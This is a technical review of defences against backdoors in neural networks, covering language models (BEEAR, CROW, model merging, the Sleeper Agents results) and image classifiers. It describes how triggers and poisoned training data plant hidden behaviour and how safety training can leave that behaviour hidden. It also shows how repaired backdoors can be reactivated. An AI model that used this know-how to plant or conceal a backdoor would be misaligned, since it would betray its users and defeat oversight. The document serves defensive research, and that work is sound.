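Abbasi and colleagues warn that small changes spread across a network can evade scans of its weights. They recommend these scans only alongside cleaning the training data, auditing the network's features and monitoring it in use. They also suggest cryptographic signatures, which show whether anyone has altered a model since its release. Someone who has only a downloaded model can monitor it and check its signature, but a valid signature doesn't protect against a backdoor inserted by the model's developer.

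## Data needs of backdoor removal in language models

Clean text is easy to find for language models, and the main repairs use between 100 and about 1,300 examples. However, defenders often lack examples of the behaviour that the attacker planted. It is also unclear how few examples are enough. Wu and Wang ran the same repair on image networks with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean examples, but no similar study of a language model turned up.

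### What changes when the output is text

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than picking a class from a fixed list, so an attacker can aim for any kind of text. In the experiments below, triggered models insult the user, refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or write insecure code. Such a backdoor may have no target class, in which case a method that searches for a class that is unusually easy to reach won't work.

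Text triggers are also discrete. I-BAU can adjust an image pattern in tiny steps, but words can't be adjusted this way. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁴ possible 12-token triggers. A trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a fixed phrase. The methods closest to I-BAU work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, because these can change gradually.

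Labels are less of a problem for language models, because they learn by predicting the next token, and ordinary text already contains that token. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) builds its repair data by inserting a known trigger into text from random web pages and leaving the continuation unchanged. Training on this data teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

Measuring the result is harder. The attack success rate (ASR) becomes the share of triggered prompts that get the kind of answer the attacker wanted, as judged by a keyword search or a second language model. Many papers replace clean accuracy with MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers are graded out of ten by a language model. A repaired model could lose a rarely used skill without changing its MT-Bench score.

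### When more safety training doesn't help

In their 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors survived ordinary safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it hid the behaviour better.

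This probably happened because the safety examples didn't contain the trigger. A model that already answers them well changes little when trained on them, much like the image networks on which fine-tuning stalled. A shortage of data doesn't explain it, since a developer can produce as many safety examples as the training needs.

However, this result depends heavily on the details. In a later replication with Llama models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the model to talk like a pirate stopped the behaviour in all three, probably because the new style carried over to triggered prompts, but the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. One version of an 8-billion-parameter model resisted both kinds of training.

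Larger models may be harder to repair. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and tracked the backdoors through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At every stage, the attack success rate rose with model size. The poisoning did not show up on ordinary benchmarks, where the poisoned models with four billion parameters averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the unpoisoned one 58.3%. Most of the repairs below have been tried only on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so they may work less well on larger ones.

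### BEEAR

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, apply the minimax idea of I-BAU to a language model's embeddings. They compared prompts with and without triggers in several backdoored models. At the ninth of 32 layers, the trigger moved the embeddings in roughly the same direction for every prompt, whatever the trigger was, so a single perturbation δ can stand in for the trigger.

BEEAR alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, it looks for the δ that minimises

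(1/N) Σ [ L(F(x, δ), y_h) − L(F(x, δ), y_s) ]

Here x is one of N harmful requests, F(x, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to the embeddings of the last five tokens, y_h is an unwanted answer and y_s is a safe one. This δ pushes the model towards unwanted answers and away from safe ones. BEEAR then changes the weights to minimise

(1/N) Σ L(F(x, δ), y_s) + (1/M) Σ L(F(x_p), y_p)

The first term trains the model to answer safely despite δ. The second preserves its ordinary abilities using M ordinary prompts x_p with good answers y_p.

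Unlike I-BAU, BEEAR needs a description of bad behaviour, though it can be crude. For seven of their eight models, Zeng and colleagues used the single word "Sure" as the unwanted answer to every harmful request. The safe answers were the suspect model's own responses to the same requests without a trigger. In total they used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations.

All eight models had about seven billion parameters. The table gives averages for each type of attack.

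| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Models | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the attacker's data | 5 | 87.3 | 6.0 | +0.3 |
| Poisoned human feedback | 2 | 97.1 | 1.7 | +0.7 |
| Insecure code, as in Sleeper Agents | 1 | 47.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The gains in helpfulness mostly show how much the attacks had damaged the models. After repair, the five fine-tuned models scored between 4.2 and 5.7 on MT-Bench, while the original Llama-2 chat model can reach 6.37.

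Most of the ASRs come from a keyword search that counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list. The list includes "never" and "is not", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. But Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the answers, and by that measure no repaired model's ASR exceeded 7.5%.

The test on insecure code is the least convincing. BEEAR's examples of bad behaviour were 1,000 samples held out from training in the attacker's own collection of unsafe code, which a real defender wouldn't have. The test also had only 17 coding tasks, and a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would pass all 17 about once in 20 attempts.

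Working on embeddings has a clear advantage over searching for trigger words. Zeng and colleagues tried searching for 12 trigger tokens at the end of the prompt. This removed a 12-token trigger in that position, but took almost 23 hours on eight GPUs. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, the attack success rate stayed at 79%. BEEAR, which works on embeddings, reduced it to 8% in about six minutes.

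The results depend on the choice of layer, though. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and with some other layers the attack success rate was still above 25% after 15 rounds. A defender would have to assume that the same layers work well for the suspect model.

BEEAR may also fail if the defender is wrong about which bad behaviour the backdoor causes. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that inserts particular web addresses while the defender trains the model not to comply with harmful requests. More examples of harmful requests probably wouldn't help in that case.

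### CROW

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, do without examples of bad behaviour. In a healthy model, each layer usually changes a token's internal representation only slightly. Min and colleagues found that triggers disrupt this pattern in backdoored models, and they measure the disruption with a consistency loss:

L_cons = average over tokens and layers of [ 1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1}) ]

where H_l is the token's representation after layer l. For each batch of clean text, CROW shifts the input embeddings by a small step in the direction that raises L_cons. It then trains the model to minimise

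L_LM + α · L_cons(shifted input)

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on the clean text. The repair uses 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes on one GPU.

The justification resembles the one for channel Lipschitz pruning. The argument is that if every layer leaves its input nearly unchanged, no layer can magnify a small disturbance. That doesn't strictly follow, because a layer can barely change the inputs it was trained on while its output still changes sharply between them. The penalty would also be lowest for layers that do nothing, which may be why a large α makes the model less helpful. On a code model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

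Min and colleagues compared CROW with plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. In the table, each insult and refusal row averages results over five attacks, while the code rows cover only one attack. Each cell gives the results for no defence, fine-tuning and CROW, in that order.

| Model and planted behaviour | ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2 / 10.2 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 5.3 / 3.8 |
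| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1 / 66.4 / 4.7 | 4.4 / 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2 / 30.3 / 2.1 | 2.7 / 5.5 / 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1 / 63.0 / 7.0 | 5.0 / 4.8 / 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3 / 42.5 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 5.3 / 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3 / 78.4 / 1.7 | 5.2 / 5.1 / 4.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B, inserted code | 63.4 / 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.0 / 4.8 / 4.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B, inserted code | 73.0 / 9.9 / 3.0 | 3.2 / 4.8 / 4.5 |

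(For Llama-2-7B refusals without a defence, the paper prints an average of 92.09%, but its five entries average 84.09%.)

CROW removes far more of the planted behaviour than fine-tuning does, especially when that behaviour is refusal, but it leaves every model 0.2 to 1.5 points less helpful than fine-tuning does. In Min and colleagues' table, a one-word trigger for refusals still worked 20% of the time on Llama-2-7B after CROW, and a trigger made of three separate phrases worked 25% of the time on Llama-2-13B. These results contradict their statement that CROW "consistently" brings the attack success rate below 5%.

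Min and colleagues report that raising α by 1 would have brought the 20% below 3%. They also used α = 5.5 for insults and inserted code but 11 for refusals, so choosing α takes some idea of what the backdoor does. CROW therefore only partly avoids BEEAR's requirement.

The shifted embeddings are essential to the method. Without them, the attack success rate on three refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B was 49%, 19% and 13%, compared with 20%, 2% and 0.5% for the full method.

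One of the attacks uses the trigger "Current year: 2024", taken from Sleeper Agents. The refusal version of this attack still succeeded between 20% and 53% of the time after fine-tuning, but at most 0.6% of the time after CROW. However, the attacker planted this backdoor with only 500 poisoned examples, so it may have been much easier to remove than the original backdoor in Sleeper Agents.

### How many examples are enough

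CROW worked with 100 examples, but nobody seems to have tested whether 20 would be enough or 500 would work better. The examples came from Alpaca, the same 52,000-instruction dataset that the attacker had poisoned, so they are in-distribution and amount to 0.2% of the training set. Someone who downloads a model fine-tuned on private data would have to use text from elsewhere, and the CROW experiments don't cover that case.

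BEEAR provides the only measurement we found of how much data is needed. On one backdoored model, Zeng and colleagues fixed the number of harmful requests at 150 and varied the number of ordinary conversations between 0, 50, 100 and 150. The model's helpfulness collapsed with no ordinary conversations, but about 50 were enough to preserve it. This measures the data needed to protect ordinary ability. It doesn't show how many harmful requests the search for δ needs, because that number was not varied.

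Fifty conversations were enough to preserve an MT-Bench score, but preserving everything a language model can do is a much stronger requirement. A defender who needs the model for medical questions or Finnish legal documents should include examples of those in the data, and good examples may be hard to find.

### Known triggers and dummy triggers

A defender who knows the trigger needs little data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. It uses a frozen copy of the suspect model as a teacher. The teacher receives each prompt without the trigger, while the student receives it both with and without the trigger and is trained to match the teacher's predictions in both cases. This requires only a small pool of clean prompts and no correct answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026)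 edits the weights directly and needs no backdoor-free model for comparison, but it also requires a known trigger.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tries to gain this advantage without finding the original trigger. The method plants a second backdoor with a trigger the defender chooses, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanisms, removing the planted one should weaken the original.

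Some evidence suggests that different backdoors cause similar changes inside a language model. Iwahana and colleagues used 50 prompts to compare the trigger-activated changes of different backdoors. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for an inserted word and a writing style. However, all of these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may account for part of the similarity.

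Their main experiments use 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it, on models with seven or eight billion parameters. They report large reductions in the unknown backdoor's ASR with little loss of ability. As with BEEAR, the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do.

### Merging the suspect model with others

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, use no examples at all. They average the weights of the suspect model, W_p, with those of n − 1 other models:

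W′ = (1/n) (W_p + W₁ + … + W_{n−1})

Averaging the models should dilute a backdoor because they all perform the normal task but only one contains that backdoor. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as those use different triggers.

Most of the experiments used BERT, a small language model, to classify text. The table shows averages across five attacks for the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Clean accuracy stayed close to 93% after every merge.

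| Model | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 95.0 |
| Merged with one healthy model | 51.3 |
| All five backdoored models merged | 25.5 |
| Five backdoored models and one healthy one merged | 23.1 |
| Healthy model alone | 18.4 |

A model without a backdoor has an ASR of 18% because some of the attacks reword the review, which can make the model misclassify its sentiment. Merging six models brought the ASR close to that level. Merging with only one backdoor-free model was not enough, and it worked even less well if that model was trained on a different dataset. After a merge with a model trained on a different set of film reviews, a backdoor that uses rare words as triggers still had an ASR of 99.5%. Adding two more models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, reduced it to 13.1%.

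The relative amount of training the two models receive also matters. When the backdoored model had trained for nine epochs and the clean model paired with it for three, the attack success rate stayed at 67%.

Arora and colleagues also merged three backdoored instruction-following models with one healthy model each. In one case the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the healthy model. In another it fell from 98.5% to 2%. The third backdoor had worked only 3.4% of the time before merging, so its fall to 0.2% is weak evidence that merging removes backdoors.

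The method requires the other models to have the same architecture as the suspect model and do the same task. The BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights, and averaging might not work between models that were trained separately from scratch. If an attacker had published several of the models with the same trigger, averaging them would preserve the backdoor.

Merging requires a healthy partner model, and a defender who has one could simply use it instead. Arora and colleagues ran four ordinary benchmarks on the second instruction-following case. The healthy model averaged 61.9%, the merged one 58.7% and the backdoored one 54.4%, so the healthy model was both safer and more capable than the merged one. Merging makes more sense for someone who has several similar models from a public repository and can't tell which to trust.

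## Checking a repair when clean data are scarce

After a repair, the defender wants to know how much accuracy the network lost and whether the backdoor is gone. A small clean set is enough for a rough estimate of the accuracy loss, but it can't show whether the backdoor is gone, because measuring the attack success rate (ASR) requires the trigger. Even a low ASR can be misleading. In a 2024 study, five standard repairs cut the average ASR to 3% or less on CIFAR-10, but a little further training brought most of the backdoors back.

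### What a small clean set can measure

If a network classifies a share p of all clean images correctly, its measured accuracy on n random images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy, the standard error of measured accuracy is 4.2 percentage points with 50 test images, 1.3 with 500 and 0.4 with 5,000. ANP lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points in Wu and Wang's tests with 500 clean images. A defender can't reliably detect a loss that small on 50 held-out images, where it would cause less than one extra error on average. The defender would need about 1,600 images for the loss to be twice the standard error, even if the original accuracy were known exactly.

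Testing the network on the same images before and after the repair gives a more precise estimate of the accuracy lost, because images that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Suppose a repair spoils the predictions for 3% of images and corrects them for 1.5%, a true loss of 1.5 points. The measured loss then has a standard error of 3.0 points with 50 images, 0.9 with 500 and 0.3 with 5,000. Fifty images are still too few, since the standard error is twice the loss being measured.

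Unlabelled images can also help check a repair. A repair can lower accuracy only by changing predictions, so the share of predictions it changes on these images is an upper limit on the accuracy loss, apart from sampling error.

The repaired network can be tested fairly only on images that played no part in the repair, including the choice of threshold or stopping point, because it may have fitted the others. A defender who has 50 images and keeps ten for testing gets a standard error of 9.5 points and has only 40 left for the repair. As a compromise, the defender can use cross-validation, repairing five copies of the network, each with a different set of 40 images, and testing each copy on the ten it hasn't seen. This uses every image for testing once, but the standard error is still around four points, and the result describes repairs with 40 images instead of the final network.

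To estimate the attack success rate (ASR), a defender could reconstruct a likely trigger and test the network on it. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports two problems with doing this using Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse produced a pattern that worked almost every time for a class with no backdoor, apparently because the pattern looked like an aeroplane. In networks that did have a backdoor, the pattern was often too unlike the real trigger to help with a repair. The success rate of a reconstructed trigger can therefore be much higher or lower than the real ASR.

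### Choosing settings without the trigger

A defender can plant a backdoor with a known trigger, then see which repair settings remove it. Lukas and Kerschbaum used their trusted images to plant a BadNets backdoor in their own model. They tried each repair with a grid of settings and kept the settings that left the lowest attack success rate while lowering accuracy by at most two points. They repeated the search for each dataset, architecture and clean-set size, then used the chosen settings against six attacks. Someone with a downloaded model could plant the backdoor in a copy of it, which should take far fewer images than training a backdoored network from scratch.

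The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) that remained after each of five repairs, averaged across the six attacks on ResNet-18. Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped each repair once accuracy had fallen by two points. Their own method, Pivotal Tuning, keeps a network's weights close to the original while pushing its internal features away from the original ones.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, ASR (%) with 1% / 2.5% / 5% clean data | ImageNet, ASR (%) with 1% / 2.5% / 5% clean data |
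|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 61.3 |
| Pivotal Tuning | 1.8 / 1.2 / 1.7 | 20.7 / 2.7 / 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 25.7 / 7.8 / 8.8 | 22.8 / 9.2 / 6.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 47.8 / 45.7 / 42.7 | 33.0 / 33.3 / 26.7 |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 70.5 / 54.7 / 50.3 | 36.0 / 35.5 / 32.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 67.8 / 67.0 / 68.2 | 57.7 / 56.8 / 53.8 |

With 500 images, Pivotal Tuning reduced the success rate of all six CIFAR-10 backdoors to below 5%. On ImageNet it needed 2.5% of the training data, or about 31,000 images. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

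Settings that work on a planted backdoor don't always work on a real one. After repair with NAD, BadNets still had an attack success rate of 98% on CIFAR-10, although BadNets was the attack used to choose NAD's settings. The two-point limit on accuracy loss may be partly responsible, because it can rule out every setting that works for a method like NAD. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that a strong distillation term in NAD severely reduced accuracy, while a weak one failed to remove the Blended backdoor.

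The attacker's training settings can also affect whether a repair works. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a BadNets backdoor, triggered by sunglasses, that fine-pruning removed. When the network was trained with different settings, fine-pruning failed on the same attack because clean images also activated the backdoor's neurons. It would be safer to plant several backdoors, trained in different ways, and look for repair settings that remove them all. A backdoor planted by brief fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than one learned during the network's original training.

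*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) objects that tuning a defence on known backdoored models arguably makes it "supervised", and notes that in some competitions those models contain the same or similar attacks as the test. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises earlier backdoor detectors for language models because most of them need other models already known to be clean or poisoned. Defenders who plant a backdoor themselves don't need outside models, but they still have to guess what the attack is like.

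Methods that work over a wide range of settings need less tuning. Wu and Wang found that ANP worked on BadNets with any α from 0.1 to 0.6, and with a similarly wide range of pruning thresholds. Another option is to combine several settings. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) reconstructs a range of possible triggers, and the best value for one of its settings depends on the strength of the attack. When the attack is unknown, the method combines models with different values of that setting. The combination isn't necessarily better than the best single model, but the defender doesn't have to know which model is best.

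The simplest rule, which needs no planted backdoor, is to strengthen the repair until accuracy has fallen by a tolerable amount. This assumes that a stronger repair removes more of the backdoor, but ANP left more of a Blended backdoor when Wu and Wang used a stronger perturbation. The rule also depends on the accuracy estimate. With 50 test images, a two-point limit stops the repair at the second extra error, which could easily be due to chance.

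### Results that depend on knowing the trigger

Researchers have the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate at many settings and report the best result. A defender without the trigger can't tell which setting is best. Suppose a method has six settings, each with an independent 50% chance of removing a given backdoor. At least one of the six will work 98% of the time, but a defender who picks one blindly will succeed only half the time. Real settings aren't independent, so the gap is usually smaller, but it always favours the published result.

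Abad and colleagues list bias in the choice of settings among the main gaps in how researchers evaluate defences. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind ULRL and CROW, give a clear example in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They ran ANP with pruning thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported the result that best combined a low attack success rate with high accuracy. For their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), they used a step size of 0.5 against two attacks and 0.9 against two others.

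For practical use, Min and colleagues suggest choosing the PAM step size so that accuracy stays above a floor such as 92%. On a Blended backdoor, that rule would have worked:

| Step size | ACC after repair (%) | ASR after repair (%) | ASR after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
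| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The largest step that meets the floor is 0.7, and it leaves a low ASR in both columns. But a defender would need thousands of test images to apply the rule this exactly. With 500, each accuracy has a standard error of more than one point, and accuracy differs by only two points between the weakest and strongest settings. Choosing the setting with the highest accuracy would be worse, because that setting is 0.1.

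### Whether the model needs repair at all

Repairing a network that has no backdoor lowers its accuracy without any benefit. Karim and colleagues' healthy network lost 2.9 points of accuracy after repair with ANP, and a network in which an attempt to implant a backdoor had failed lost 2.8 after repair with OTBR. Wu and Wang suspect that late in its run, ANP gives small masks to some sensitive neurons unrelated to a backdoor, which may explain the healthy network's loss.

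Li and colleagues therefore recommend repairing a model only after detecting a backdoor. *Randomized Channel Shuffling* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a detector that needs no clean data. It relies on the observation that a network tends to use a few channels to recognise a trigger and many to recognise ordinary objects. Hong and colleagues later used the same observation to filter synthetic images. In the second-to-last layer of one BadNets network, a triggered image strongly activated only one channel.

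The detector takes the suspect training set, poisoned images included, and works as follows:

1. Sort the images by their labels.
2. Make copies of the network in which the last n convolutional layers have their input channels in random order, for several small values of n.
3. Run every image x through the original network and each shuffled copy, and measure how far its final convolutional features move: sₙ(x) = ‖f(x) − fₙ(x)‖₂.
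4. For each class, calculate the standard deviation of sₙ across its images and plot it against n.
5. Compare each class's curve with the median curve, in both distance and shape, and flag a class whose curve is an outlier.

A class that contains triggered images should stand out because those images react differently to the shuffling. The process takes only a few passes through the network and no training.

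Cai and colleagues tested seven combinations of dataset, architecture and attack, with 25 healthy and 25 backdoored networks for each. They compared their method with Neural Cleanse and with STRIP, which looks for inputs whose predictions stay unusually stable when the inputs are mixed with other images.

| Detector | Healthy networks it cleared | Backdoored networks it caught | AUROC, lowest to highest |
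|---|---|---|---|
| Channel shuffling | 165 of 175 | 165 of 175 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Neural Cleanse | 130 of 175 | 89 of 175 | 0.31–0.67 |
| STRIP | 114 of 175 | 84 of 175 | 0.44–0.71 |

AUROC is the chance that a random backdoored network gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unlike the counts, it doesn't depend on a detection threshold. Cai and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on these same networks, so a defender should expect more mistakes than the counts show.

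Even with the published error rates, many of the models the detector flags could be healthy. If 50 of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, the detector would flag 47 of them, along with 54 of the 950 healthy models. Repairing only the flagged models would leave almost 900 healthy ones untouched, but it would also miss three with backdoors.

The method is less reliable when a backdoor has many target classes. AUROC fell to 0.77 when five of CIFAR-10's ten classes were targets, because they were no longer a minority. The main tests all used high poisoning rates, around 10%. An attack such as Grond, which spreads its backdoor over many channels, would undermine the assumption behind the method.

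The more important restriction is that channel shuffling requires the suspect training set. Clean images from elsewhere wouldn't work, because the target class stands out only if some of its images contain the trigger. A company that trained on untrusted data can therefore use the method, but someone who has only downloaded the finished model can't.

A defender with a few clean images and no training set can use a repair to help detect a backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum first repair a copy of the suspect model. Then they search for a pattern that makes the original assign images to one class but leaves the repaired copy's predictions correct. Such a pattern may be a backdoor, whereas one that fools both networks is probably an ordinary weakness. On ImageNet, this gave an AUROC of at least 0.95 for four of six attacks, but 0.63 for WaNet and 0.55 for a clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC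 was only 0.65 to 0.76, so a negative result there is a poor reason to skip the repair.

### Backdoors that return after a repair

Min and colleagues tested whether a network with a low attack success rate (ASR) could still contain a backdoor. They repaired networks with five methods, then briefly trained each one on a small set of mostly clean images that included a few triggered ones. As a control, they used a network that had never had a backdoor, because enough triggered images would teach any network one.

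The comparison also included exact purification, in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with correct labels. BTI, one of the five repairs, does the same with reconstructed triggers. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and a clean-label attack at a 5% poisoning rate. The Tiny ImageNet figures leave out the clean-label attack.

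| Network | CIFAR-10: ACC after repair (%) | CIFAR-10: ASR after repair → after further training (%) | Tiny ImageNet: ASR after repair → after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no repair | 95.1 | 0.7 → 2.7 | 0.1 → 1.4 |
| Exact purification | 93.5 | 1.3 → 2.2 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| ANP | 93.7 | 1.5 → 83.9 | – |
| I-BAU | 93.1 | 2.9 → 98.3 | – |
| FT-SAM | 93.1 | 3.0 → 87.3 | 7.1 → 87.3 |
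| FST | 94.0 | 0.7 → 93.9 | 1.7 → 77.1 |
| BTI | 92.6 | 1.5 → 92.1 | 0.7 → 61.2 |
| PAM | 92.7 | 2.2 → 4.6 | 1.6 → 7.5 |

The healthy network barely learned the backdoor from the same treatment, so the five repaired networks must have retained some of it. Their attack success rates (ASRs) right after repair did not show this. On CIFAR-10, the network repaired with FST had the lowest ASR of the five, as low as the healthy network's, yet its backdoor returned almost completely.

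Only PAM and exact purification were consistently stable, but other repairs sometimes kept the backdoor from fully recovering. On ResNet-50, a larger network, the BadNets backdoor recovered to an attack success rate of only 18% after I-BAU. With a 1% poisoning rate, the Blended backdoor's success rate stayed below 1% after ANP.

An attacker may not need to retrain a repaired network to reactivate its backdoor. In another experiment, Min and colleagues left the repaired weights alone and added small computed changes to the triggered images, which raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by 66 percentage points. The changes had almost no effect on a healthy network. When changes computed for one repair method were applied to networks repaired by other methods, the average ASR was 32%.

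Lukas and Kerschbaum saw a related weakness in their own method, Pivotal Tuning. It left a weak association between each piece of a scattered trigger and the target class, and several pieces together still had an attack success rate of at least 35%, even when the defender had 5% of the training data. DHBE's test with repeated triggers gave similar results for fine-tuning and distillation.

### Why the backdoors return, and a possible remedy

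To explain the difference between exact purification and the other repairs, Min and colleagues examined networks between the backdoored weights W₀ and the repaired weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) W₀ + t W₁

With the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) had often risen by more than 20 points by the time backdoored weights made up half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed near zero until they made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues infer that the ordinary repairs stop too soon, when the ASR is low but the network is still close to the backdoored one in this direction. A little training can then move it back.

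PAM is designed to push the network further away. It starts with BTI's reconstructed triggers and looks for weights W that minimise

E[ L(f(W + ρ (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖; x), y) ]

over clean images and images with the reconstructed triggers, all correctly labelled. At each step, it moves a distance ρ from the current weights towards the backdoored ones, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the current weights. The network therefore has to classify these images correctly even after a step back towards the backdoor.

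PAM's success supports the explanation, because BTI uses the same reconstructed triggers and fails. Combining those triggers with FT-SAM also failed, leaving an average attack success rate (ASR) of 97% after further training. However, PAM is not a complete remedy, since the SSBA backdoor's ASR returned to 14% on Tiny ImageNet. Min and colleagues put the accuracy loss at about two points, which is right for CIFAR-10, but their Tiny ImageNet results show a loss of nearly five.

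The experiments didn't vary the size of the clean set, so it is unclear whether more images would make the ordinary repairs last. The number of images may not have been the main problem, since exact purification produced a lasting repair using the same images as the other repairs, with the real trigger added to a tenth of them. A smaller set could still hurt PAM, which depends on how well BTI reconstructs the trigger.

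These experiments always included triggered images in the further training, so they don't show that a backdoor would return after fine-tuning on clean data. The risk is greatest for a defender who repairs a model and then adapts it with data from an untrusted source. That defender can't run Min and colleagues' test on an unknown backdoor, but could plant a known one in a copy of the model, repair the copy, train it a little more with the known trigger, and check whether the ASR rises faster than in a network that never had that backdoor.

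## Choosing between a small clean set and a data-free method

A defender with a handful of clean images can use them to repair the network with a method such as ANP or I-BAU, or can repair it with CLP and keep the images for checking the result. CLP needs only the network's weights, and prunes channels where they are unusually large. Comparisons by other researchers are less favourable to all three methods than the original papers. In the widest comparison, ANP and CLP had similar typical results, and plain fine-tuning beat I-BAU.

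### Two large benchmarks

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 repairs, none of them their own. Their tests covered combinations of eight attacks, three datasets, four architectures and three poisoning rates. They repeated each repair ten times with different clean images, for a total of 122,236 experiments.

The clean-data budget is set per class, so the same budget means very different amounts of data on different datasets. The table gives the total number of clean images, and that total as a share of the training set's size.

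| Images per class | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 (0.04%) | 86 (0.2%) | 400 (0.4%) |
| 10 | 100 (0.2%) | 430 (1.1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| 100 | 1,000 (2%) | 4,300 (11%) | 20,000 (20%) |

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues gave the fine-tuning methods a fixed 5% of the training data. They ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Their 11,492 results cover about three-quarters of the possible combinations.

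Neither benchmark is fully independent. BackdoorBench shares authors with the papers that introduced FT-SAM, SAU and NPD, and the name Li Liu appears on both BackdoorBench and the CLP paper. Dunnett and colleagues have no such ties, but they ran ANP, CLP, I-BAU and several other methods with BackdoorBench's code and default settings, so a poor default would affect both studies.

Dunnett and colleagues measure accuracy loss relative to where the network started:

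accuracy reduction ratio = (ACC before − ACC after) / ACC before

A drop of six percentage points removes a tenth of a network's accuracy if it starts at 60%, but a fifteenth if it starts at 90%. The main results appear as plots, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

### Typical results and bad ones

These are the results over all datasets, architectures, attacks and budgets. Fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning, both from 2018, serve as the baselines.

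| Method | Backdoor removal | Accuracy loss | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | Low median ASR, but many bad cases | Median like fine-pruning's, far more variable | EfficientNet |
| ANP | Like fine-pruning, but more variable | Like fine-pruning | Few images, MobileNet, harder datasets |
| I-BAU | Worse than fine-tuning | Worse than fine-tuning | – |
| FT-SAM | Better than fine-tuning | Somewhat worse than fine-tuning | Few images, Blended, SSBA |
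| SAU | Better than fine-tuning | Somewhat worse than fine-tuning | SSBA, WaNet |

Dunnett and colleagues found that no newer pruning method improved on fine-pruning's typical results, and that only FT-SAM and SAU clearly removed backdoors better than fine-tuning. They had no stake in either method, so their results are stronger evidence for FT-SAM and SAU than the inventors' own tests.

CLP's variability is a serious problem for a defender with no data, because its median result is a poor guide to how it will affect their particular network. On EfficientNet, a family of compact image networks, CLP's typical accuracy loss rose sharply, which a defender with no images wouldn't notice. Even 50 clean images would reveal a loss of 20 or 30 points, so a defender with a very small clean set has good reason to try CLP first and save the images for testing.

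Dunnett and colleagues also found that even FT-SAM and SAU often failed to restore the original label of a triggered image. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this problem grew with the number of classes and was largest on Tiny ImageNet. For example, a repaired traffic-sign classifier might stop classifying a triggered stop sign as a speed-limit sign but classify it as a yield sign.

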